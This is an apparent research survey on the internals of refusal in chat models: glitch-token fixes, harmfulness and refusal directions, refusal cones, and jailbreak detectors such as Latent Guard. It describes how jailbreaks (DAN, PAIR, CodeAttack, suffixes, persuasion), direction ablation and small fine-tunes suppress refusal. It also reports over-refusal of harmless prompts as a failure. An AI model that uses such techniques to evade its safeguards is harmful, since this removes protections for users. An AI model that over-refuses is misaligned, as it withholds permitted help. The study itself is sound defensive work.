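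Methods for repairing glitch tokens change different parts of the process, so comparing them helps to locate the fault. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchEdit, which mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) added small trainable branches to the network that switch on only for certain inputs. GlitchPatch replaces a glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that spell exactly the same text, leaving the model unchanged.

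*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these methods on ten models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. On average, adjusting the MLP values as GlitchProber does repaired 25% of the glitch tokens, while editing embeddings repaired 58%, adding branches 71% and replacing tokens 85%. Moving an embedding towards normal ones, as GlitchEdit does, is therefore often enough to restore normal behaviour. GlitchPatch gives the clearest evidence that the fault lies in the vocabulary entry, because it changes only how the same text is divided into tokens.

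Tang and colleagues used the broad definition, under which a token fails if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary were glitch tokens. This qualifies the evidence, because splitting a long token into shorter ones could make spelling and counting easier even if the token had been well trained. But when the researchers counted only tokens that failed the repetition task, the new method still repaired 82% of them.

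Removing glitch tokens from the tokenizer also breaks some normal tokens, because byte-pair encoding needs some glitch tokens as intermediate steps. In Qwen3.8, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer has to form it before it can form the normal token "Infrastructure". Deleting the rules that produce glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B repaired 37% of them and broke 10% of the normal tokens. Replacing glitch tokens after the tokenizer has finished avoids this damage.

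### In what sense these tokens form a region

Severely under-trained tokens form a region in the embedding table because training has left their rows almost unchanged or has pushed them all in a similar direction. This region is at the centre in GPT-J and at the outer edge in GPT-2 XL, so a boundary that isolates these tokens in one model may enclose the most common words in another. The method for finding the region transfers to other models better than the boundary does, provided that the developer knows whether the embeddings are tied and how weight decay worked.

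Glitch tokens in the broad sense have no comparable region. In the later layers of Llama 2, they scatter around a compact group of normal tokens. A detector for those layers would work better if it measured how far a token is from normal tokens rather than how close it is to known glitch tokens.

Together, the two findings don't show that a tight cluster in the embedding table breaks up as it passes through the layers. Only about 20 of Llama 2 7B's tokens passed the strict test for under-training, too few to stand out in any plot among Zhang and colleagues' 6,425 glitch tokens. Tracking the confirmed tokens separately, layer by layer, would show whether they stay together, but not where whole prompts of unusual text lie, since a prompt can be unusual even if every token in it is common.

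## Harmfulness and refusal as two separate features

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a difference between the hidden states of the two sets could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues, for example, took the difference in mean hidden states between instructions labelled harmful and harmless, measured its effect on refusal, and found that it controls whether the model refuses.

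How to repair a model that answers harmful requests depends on why it answers them. More or better safety data would help if the model doesn't represent a request as harmful, but if it does and answers anyway, it needs a stronger link between that representation and refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot show which problem a model has.

### Requests on which the two come apart

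Models' refusals do not always match the harmfulness of the request. Models answer some harmful requests even without a jailbreak, and they refuse some harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Llama 3, for instance, would not explain how to "strangle options" for profit (a strangle is a trade in financial options) or how to "sever" one's employment with a company. The XSTest benchmark measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that Llama 3.1 8B refused about 11% of the benchmark's safe prompts.

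Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used both kinds of mistake to test whether hidden states are grouped by harmfulness or by refusal. They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions, the last instruction token and the last template token. They had reason to expect the positions to differ, because leaving out the template tokens that follow the user's text lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

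At each position and layer, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests to get one centre, μ_R, and those of accepted harmless requests to get another, μ_A. They then scored other prompts by the difference between two cosine similarities:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_R) − cos(h, μ_A)

A positive score means that the hidden state h is closer in direction to μ_R, the centre of the refused harmful requests, than to μ_A. For example, cosines of 0.83 with μ_R and 0.79 with μ_A give a score of 0.04. Scaling h to length 1 and taking its dot product with the fixed vector μ_R/|μ_R| − μ_A/|μ_A| gives the same score. The rule is therefore a linear probe with a boundary through the origin, and the subtraction cancels most of what the two centres have in common.

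Neither centre includes any of the model's mistakes, so the mistakes could fall on either side. This is where they fell on average:

| Kind of request | Nearer centre at the last instruction token | Nearer centre at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The models' representations of prompts clustered by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. The clustering by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tested the tokens around and between these positions. The last instruction token was the only position where harmful prompts the model accepted and harmless prompts it refused both clustered by harmfulness in all three models.

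The table uses different sets of harmful requests for the two positions. The models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers needed a third benchmark, SORRY-Bench, to find enough accepted requests for the last template token. For the last instruction token, they could also count requests that a model answered only without the template ending. This difference in requests could explain some of the contrast between the columns.

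A second analysis, on Llama 2, avoids the problem by giving every prompt both a harmfulness score, taken from the last instruction token, and a refusal score, taken from the last template token. Each score is averaged over all layers. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores. Many, but not all, of the harmful requests that it accepted still had positive harmfulness scores.

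### The angle between the two directions

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the mean hidden state for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones, both taken at the last instruction token. They defined the refusal direction as the mean for refused requests minus the mean for accepted ones, both taken at the last template token. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. For comparison, the hidden states of new requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction when the model refused them and −0.14 when it accepted them.

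Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests can make a model refuse. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

The low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. To compute both directions, the researchers mainly used harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted, so what changed was chiefly the position, and a change of position alone can turn a direction. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, demonstrated this in four small chat models. One reading of each prompt took the largest value of every coordinate across its tokens, and another took the hidden state at the last template token. With the same harmful and harmless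 labels, the two readings gave directions about 73 degrees apart. Yet each direction still worked on the other's readings, with an AUC above 0.9. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing.)

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The cosine between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later token was 0.16. When both directions were taken at the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977, because the sets of prompts used to compute them overlapped so much that the directions were bound to nearly coincide.

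The structure of the hidden states is another reason to expect a wide angle. In four models, Reblitz-Richardson found that the hidden states at the end of the template varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, while those at ordinary words in the same layers varied along more than 33. A direction measured at the words is unlikely to reappear among so few dimensions, whatever it represents. The evidence for two features therefore has to come from the mismatched requests and from interventions.

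The last instruction token also poses a problem because it is often a punctuation mark. Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful prompts in AdvBench all ended with a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a common source of harmless instructions, rarely did. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99.

Zhao and colleagues used both AdvBench and Alpaca. If their harmful prompts mostly ended in full stops, a harmless question that the model refused could have been grouped with the harmless prompts because of its question mark. But there is no obvious reason why a direction that encoded only punctuation would change a model's answer to a question about harm.

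### The reply-inversion test

The harmfulness and refusal directions can both make a model decline a request, so refusals alone do not show that they work differently. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which more perceived harm should produce a yes instead of a refusal. With a harmless request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", it works like this:

1. The researchers add a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model is to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without any intervention, it should answer "No".
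2. They add the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of the tokens before the question and let the model answer again.
3. They start afresh and add the refusal direction instead.

On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". If both directions simply made the model decline, the answer would have stayed "No" in both cases. On harmful requests, for which the right answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Other wordings of the question, and a version for Llama 3, gave similar results.

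Moving the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers about the request. This is causal evidence because the text stayed the same and only the hidden states changed.

The test is less informative about the refusal direction. Adding this direction pushes the model towards "No", which is also the correct answer for a harmless request. If the direction had also made the request seem more harmful, the push towards "No" could have hidden the change. Harmful requests have the same problem, because subtracting the direction favours "Certainly", which is the correct answer for them.

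The researchers also steered different tokens in the two conditions, adding the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question but the refusal direction to every input token, including the template. When they added the refusal direction only to the instruction tokens, it had almost no effect. This fits the view that the direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, but it could also mean that the direction does nothing at those positions.

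Any large enough vector may disturb a model's answers, whatever it represents, so a random direction of equal length is a useful control. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on two newer models. In Qwen2.5 14B, the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 23% at first, but in a rerun with a random direction as a control, the harmfulness direction flipped none and moved the replies towards "safe". The causal result may therefore not hold for every model.

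Zhao and colleagues also found that Qwen2 represents harm along different directions for different categories of risk. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the average for the corresponding refusal directions was 0.89. The researchers then subtracted different harmfulness directions on requests from the hate category. The category's own direction turned every answer into "No", as did the one for adult content, but the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of the requests. Differences in final punctuation are unlikely to explain this pattern.

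### Recognition in models that no longer refuse

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, it should be possible to remove refusal without removing the recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

Llorente-Saguer tested versions of four models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. A linear probe detected harmful prompts in these versions as well as in the originals, with AUCs within 0.003. The probe also worked in the base models, which have no chat training, and its AUC differed by at most 0.013 between versions of the same model. What the probe detects therefore does not depend on the model's tendency to refuse. The probe could still be detecting the typical topics and vocabulary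 of harmful requests, although it also distinguished these requests from XSTest's harmless prompts with alarming words.

Chat training can move the direction without erasing it. In three of the four model families, a direction fitted on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model. In Gemma 3, training rotated the direction by 73 degrees. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of harmless prompts, the old direction detected 18% of the harmful prompts in the chat model, while a newly fitted direction detected 75%.

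### What jailbreaks do to the two scores

Zhao and colleagues computed both scores for successful jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion or role-play templates. Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too, so the request resembled a harmless one even at the last instruction token.

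The researchers turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. It finds the centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and flags any prompt whose score, averaged over all layers, is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly.

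| Chat model | Detector | Suffixes | Persuasion | Templates | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100 | 41.6 | 100 | 100 | 93.9 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 100 | 0 | 76 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91 | 65 | 100 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50 | 50 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100 | 75 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |
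| | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50 | 59.4 |

Latent Guard classifies prompts by the sign of the harmfulness score, so its rows also show how often each kind of jailbreak left that score positive. The score stayed positive for almost all suffix jailbreaks and for 42% to 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, depending on the model. It stayed positive for all template jailbreaks in the two Llama models, but in Qwen2 nearly half of them scored as harmless, and Llama Guard 3 caught far more of them than Latent Guard did. So whether a template hides the harm or only blocks the refusal depends on the model as well as the attack.

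These results give another possible explanation for earlier plots in which jailbreak prompts lie close to harmless ones. Most such plots use the last template token, where prompts group by whether the model refuses them. A successful jailbreak may lie close to harmless prompts there only because the model accepted it. To show that a jailbreak made the model mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, a researcher needs evidence from a token position or direction that tracks harm.

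### Latent Guard on other data

The comparison favours Latent Guard because all the jailbreak prompts in it are harmful, so flagging too much doesn't lower a detector's score on them. On ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts, the Llama 2 version correctly classified 73% of the unsafe prompts but only 35% of the safe ones. The Qwen2 version flagged fewer prompts, and correctly classified 34% of the unsafe ones and 80% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 did better than the Qwen2 version on both, with 47% and 93%.

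On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples (such as 50) from each category raised this to 83% to 95%. The variation between categories helps to explain both results, since a centre built from one set of harmful requests may be far from requests of another kind.

Llorente-Saguer independently compared the two detectors on prompts without jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 had a slightly higher AUC than Latent Guard (0.994 versus 0.959), but it caught far more of the harmful prompts at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of harmless ones (93% versus 58%). Latent Guard needs less extra computation, because it uses hidden states that the chat model has already computed.

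### Where the directions part across layers

The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions can differ greatly across layers, which an average over all layers doesn't show. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that it peaked around layer 12 and fell in layers 20 to 28, where the two directions were most clearly separate. Qwen2.5 7B had no such peak in its middle layers, and the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers. Among five model families, the directions were most clearly separate in Llama and Gemma and less so in Mistral.

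They then measured three jailbreaks at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B. DAN tells the model to play a persona without restrictions, PAIR uses a second model to reword the request, and CodeAttack embeds the request in code.

| Successful jailbreak | Along the harmfulness direction | Along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Negative | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |

The results for DAN and PAIR agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a template leaves harmfulness visible but rewording can hide it. However, the model answered the PAIR prompts even though they scored high along the refusal direction, so a high score there does not guarantee a refusal. The pattern was less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts had moderate to high values on both the harmfulness and refusal directions. CodeAttack prompts lay close to harmless ones in both models.

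### Harmfulness and refusal in the reply

A model that fails to detect the harm in a request might still detect it while writing the answer. To test this, Chua and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of replies. They subtracted the mean for harmless replies from the mean for harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction for the reply, and the mean for harmful replies from the mean for refusals to get a refusal direction. The refusals and the harmful replies both respond to harmful requests, so comparing them isolates refusal better than comparing harmful with harmless prompts.

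At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the two reply directions was 0.27, and each was fairly well aligned with its counterpart in the prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B the similarity was 0.69, so the two reply directions were much closer to being one. Directions that are separate in the prompt can therefore be less clearly separate in the reply.

In both models, replies to DAN and PAIR scored high on both reply directions, as did replies to plain harmful requests. Replies to CodeAttack scored lower but were still distinct from harmless ones. Chua and colleagues concluded that the models recognise harmful content as they produce it, even if they missed it in the prompt. But for each kind of prompt, the researchers measured the signal at the reply token where it peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find. A harmful reply also contains harmful words, so some signal of harm would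 be likely even if the model didn't use it.

### Training the two to rise together

HARC, the method that gives Chua and colleagues' paper its name, fine-tunes a model so that harmful prompts score high on both directions. Let p_harm be the cosine of the hidden state at the last instruction token with the harmfulness direction, and p_ref that of the hidden state at the last template token with the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, training reduces

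max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

which is zero once both cosines reach 0.5. For a harmless prompt, it reduces max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalises any positive value. The same rule applies to the two directions in the reply. Further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

A judge model rated the harmfulness of the answers to four kinds of jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 1. HARC lowered the average from 0.43 to 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 in Qwen2.5 7B. Only part of this drop came from the two directions. On three of the attacks, training Llama without the terms for the directions lowered the average from 0.49 to 0.23, and adding them lowered it further to 0.12. This shows that the directions are useful for controlling the model's behaviour, but not that they are separate, because the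 training rule raises each of them independently.

HARC reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 11% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9% to 2.6% in Qwen, whereas training Llama to refuse the same harmful prompts raised it to 24%. In versions of both models with at least 70 billion parameters, HARC increased over-refusal slightly, though it remained below 7%. Anyone who can retrain the model can also undo the protection easily, since about 160 harmful examples were enough.

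Results on CodeAttack improved least, from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Qwen2.5 7B. At the end of the prompt, the models' representations of CodeAttack prompts are almost perpendicular to both directions, so the training had little signal to strengthen.

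## Whether refusal is one direction or many

Distinguishing refusal from harmfulness does not settle whether refusal is a single feature. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Later studies found other directions with a similar effect, some at right angles to the first. How much these findings contradict the original result depends on what it means to call refusal a single direction.

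### What the 2024 result established

The direction is a difference in means. Adding it to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless instructions, and erasing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. These results are causal evidence that a shift along this direction is sufficient for refusal, and that the direction is necessary for refusing harmful instructions.

Neither test shows that refusal depends only on this direction. A lamp with two switches in series goes out when someone opens either one, so a switch can be necessary without being the only control. Arditi and colleagues presented their result as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents.

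Geometry also gives a reason to expect more than one direction to pass the first test. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection of its hidden state onto some vector w exceeds a threshold. Adding any vector less than 90 degrees from w raises that projection, and a vector 60 degrees from w raises it half as much as a vector of the same length along w. A large enough push along any of these directions would then cause a refusal, even though the model uses only w. Finding a second direction that induces refusal is therefore weak evidence of a second mechanism.

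### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, set two requirements for a refusal direction:

1. The more of it a researcher adds to the hidden state, the likelier the model is to refuse, and the more the researcher subtracts, the less likely.
2. Removing it makes the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse, but leaves its behaviour on harmless prompts unchanged.

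The last condition matters because a damaged model may also stop refusing. Instead of subtracting one mean from another, the researchers used numerical optimisation to search for directions that meet both requirements. They then looked for whole sets of such directions, in the form of a cone. Take N vectors b₁ to b_N of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The cone consists of every combination

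r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no weight λ is negative and at least one is above zero.

A three-dimensional cone looks like the corner of a room. The three edges that meet in the corner, two along the floor and one up the wall, are the basis vectors. An arrow from the corner along an edge uses one basis vector, an arrow across the floor mixes two, and an arrow towards the middle of the room mixes all three. The cone contains every arrow that points into the room or along its walls and floor. It excludes arrows that point through a wall because they have a negative weight on a basis vector, and the opposite of a refusal direction makes refusal less likely.

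To check that the directions between the basis vectors also work, the researchers drew 256 directions uniformly at random from each cone and measured the effect of each on refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone did worse as dimensions were added, so the number one counts depends partly on how many weak directions one accepts. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions. The researchers suggest that this is because longer hidden states (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter version, 1,536 in the smallest) leave room for more perpendicular directions.

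A cone is compatible with the single threshold described above. If w points along the middle of a three-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges, it has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each edge and a higher one with every other direction in the cone. Pushing the hidden state along any of these directions therefore moves it towards refusal. Removing a direction is a harder test of this simple model, because removing an edge takes away only a third of the signal along w, or a fifth in a five-dimensional cone. That could still be enough to prevent refusal if harmful requests exceed the threshold by a small margin. The smaller share removed in larger cones would also explain why their directions are weaker.

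### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Changing a hidden state along one direction doesn't immediately change its projection onto a perpendicular direction, but it can do so in later layers. Suppose that a hidden state is (3, 2) and that the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, which becomes 3.5. If a researcher lowers the first number from 3 to 1, the second is still 2 before the next layer, but after it the second is 2.5 instead of 3.5.

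In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but suppressing either one still weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion than perpendicularity, called representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if suppressing either one leaves the hidden state's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer in the set.

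With this criterion built into the search, the researchers found a refusal direction that hardly interacted with the difference in means, and then several more, each independent of all the earlier ones. Every direction affected refusal more than a random vector did, though those found later had less effect. Suppressing several together had more effect than suppressing one, up to a point. The researchers also found that optimised text could reduce the hidden states' alignment with one of these directions, so the input alone can change the states along it, without an artificial intervention.

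The researchers conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but the evidence fits equally well with the idea that the independent directions are separate inputs to one decision. A smoke sensor and a heat sensor, for example, can trigger the same alarm without affecting each other, and disabling both has more effect than disabling one. The search also optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which the researchers acknowledge may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

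There is similar redundancy in the models' weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for selecting the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal. In four models, the two selections shared only 3% to 6% of their combined neurons, yet either one was enough to install refusal.

### What safety training adds

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the directions that safety training introduces. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to refuse jailbreak prompts and compared its hidden states before and after. They approximated the change with a linear map and split the map into perpendicular components, ordered by size, much as PCA does for a set of points.

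In the later layers, the largest component accurately predicted whether the model would refuse. Some smaller components responded to how a request was framed. One was most active at words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and it lowered the largest component in a later layer. Another was most active at mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and it raised the largest component. Suppressing another small component made the model vulnerable again to one type of jailbreak but not to the others, which is causal evidence that this component had a specific role. So refusal in this model had one dominant direction and several smaller ones that influenced it.

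The method always produces perpendicular components, so the right angles between these components are not a finding. The number of components also doesn't show how many directions refusal involves. A feature the model already had, such as recognising toxic text, may not appear in the change.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

These experiments all concern harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need an ability they lack, or that treat them as people. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each kind, they took the difference in means between 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

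In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had an average cosine of 0.97 or more, so random variation in the prompts sampled does not explain the differences. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

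A cosine of about 0.5 between two refusal directions may not be evidence that the kinds of refusal have something in common, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If three groups of prompts are equally far apart, their centres form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from one corner to the other two are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 could therefore arise even if the kinds of refusal shared nothing except their distance from that pool.

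Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own harmless prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. A set might include requests for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and a real private person's, which it shouldn't give, with an answerable version of each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, at the layer where they were most similar, which is better evidence of a shared component.

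A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable counterparts was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The two kinds of refusal diverged most clearly in the last few layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first determines that it will refuse and then determines the reason.

The cosine between two directions also depends on how researchers compute them. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) computed two directions from the same 10 harmful and 10 neutral prompts, one as a difference in means and the other with a support vector machine. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.68.

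Mistaken refusals fit the idea of a shared direction least well. Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that Gemma 2 9B refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the direction for refusals of harmful prompts. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, at the last template token, wrongly refused requests lie close to refused harmful ones, though the two studies used different models and prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes more principal components to explain 80% of the variance in hidden states for wrongly refused prompts than for refused harmful ones, but this could be because the harmless prompts covered a wider range of topics.

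### Different directions, similar behaviour

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the hidden states while the models answered 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At high strength, the choice of direction made little difference to how often the models refused. Across the directions, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

However, when a model refuses nearly everything, differences between the directions are hard to see. A weaker push in Gemma, equally strong for every direction, produced more varied results. The table also lists the most common reason in Gemma's refusals, from a separate test on 25 harmful prompts per direction.

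| Kind of request behind the direction | Harmless prompts refused after a weaker push | Most common reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 38% | Inability (100%) |
| Incomplete | 38% | Unclear request (76%) |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 38% | Inability (100%) |
| No determinate answer | 40% | Inability (92%) |
| Safety concerns | 56% | Harm or ethics (56%) |
| General safety set | 59% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
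| Inappropriate topics | 60% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
| Hate speech | 65% | Harm or ethics (72%) |
| XSTest prompts | 65% | Harm or ethics (60%) |
| Help with crime | 66% | Harm or ethics (88%) |
| Unqualified professional advice | 82% | Harm or ethics (100%) |

The four directions unrelated to safety caused far fewer mistaken refusals than the other seven. They mostly seem to have the same effect but more weakly, because a stronger push produced a similar balance of correct and mistaken refusals. With twice the push, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made the model refuse 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones, compared with 98% and 66% for the crime direction at the original strength. This supports the researchers' view that all 11 directions act like one knob that raises correct and mistaken refusals together.

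Removing the directions had less uniform effects, which varied greatly by direction and model. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together suppressed refusal most broadly, which is causal evidence for a shared component.

The wording of the refusals did change with the added direction. One model was asked how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the first direction most often produced refusals citing harm.

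Khindkar and Povarova tested how the direction for harmful content affects the wording of refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, they added it to 10 prompts that asked about the model itself, such as its system prompt. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but phrases about harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate of these phrases never exceeded 2.2. The increase appeared in all 10 prompts, though this is a small sample. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests had a much smaller effect on refusals.

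### A shared core and a long tail

To explain why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features from a large dictionary. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Some of the top features were shared by all 11 kinds, while others appeared in only one or a few, such as features for legal disclaimers or for brief replies stating that the model does not understand. The researchers interpret each refusal direction as a different mixture of the shared features and the more specific ones.

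Such mixtures could produce both results. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, and that all these parts are equal in length and perpendicular to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part. Pushing the hidden state along any of them therefore moves it a long way along the shared part. The shared part could determine whether the model refuses, while the specific part could affect the wording.

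The size of the core is less certain. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds, out of a dictionary of 16,384. But only about 91 features are active at a typical token in one of these layers, according to Khindkar and Povarova. Lists of 1,000 may therefore include many features that were rarely or never active on either set of prompts, and these could recur in every list even if they are unrelated to refusal. The steering results are stronger evidence, because a direction built from only 10 top features for each kind also raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, and random features had a much weaker effect.

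### How far the results conflict

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. A cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that can each control refusal, a cosine compares the average positions of different sets of prompts, and Pan and colleagues' components divide up a change made by training. None of these numbers has to equal the number of directions a researcher needs to control refusal.

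*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures the steering dimensionality of refusal, which is the smallest number of dimensions with which a researcher can reliably both induce and suppress it, with little improvement from adding more. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests. Several methods of computing that dimension gave different directions with comparable control, so one direction can be enough without being the only one that works.

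The direction that Arditi and colleagues found seems to be necessary for refusing harmful requests but not for every refusal. Suppressing this safety direction worked on safety refusals, but it did little to stop the models from refusing harmless questions when a system prompt told them to refuse everything.

Wang and colleagues also tried to control these instructed refusals with directions computed specifically for them, but even five dimensions were not enough. They take this as a sign of a more complex geometry. However, they computed the safety directions from prompts alone and the instructed-refusal directions from prompts followed by complete replies. The hidden state at the end of a refusal may represent the text just written rather than the decision to refuse, so the method could have missed a simple direction that exists earlier in the sequence.

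Researchers do not yet know whether the many directions for safety refusal belong to separate mechanisms or feed into one decision. In either case, a high projection of a prompt's hidden state onto one refusal direction can indicate that the model is likely to refuse, but a low projection does not show that it will answer, because it may refuse for another reason.

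## Where jailbreak prompts fall among the others

Researchers describe the effect of a successful jailbreak on a prompt's hidden state in two ways. In the first, a line separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the jailbreak moves the prompt to the harmless side. In the second, harmful prompts occupy a bounded region, and the jailbreak moves the prompt out of it, though not necessarily towards the harmless ones.

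A jailbreak detector may need to monitor only one direction if the first picture is right. But if the second is right, a jailbreak can leave the region in thousands of directions, so a developer would do better to map the region itself.

### Crossing a line

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, set out the first picture. They began with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, which they called anchors. The two sets were alike in format and length, so harmfulness was the main difference between them. For each of four chat models, the researchers took the final hidden state at the last token of the text and projected the anchors onto their first two principal components. In this plane, they defined the acceptance direction as

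e = (c_a − c_r) / |c_a − c_r|

where c_r is the average position of the harmful anchors, which the model should refuse, and c_a that of the harmless ones, which it should accept.

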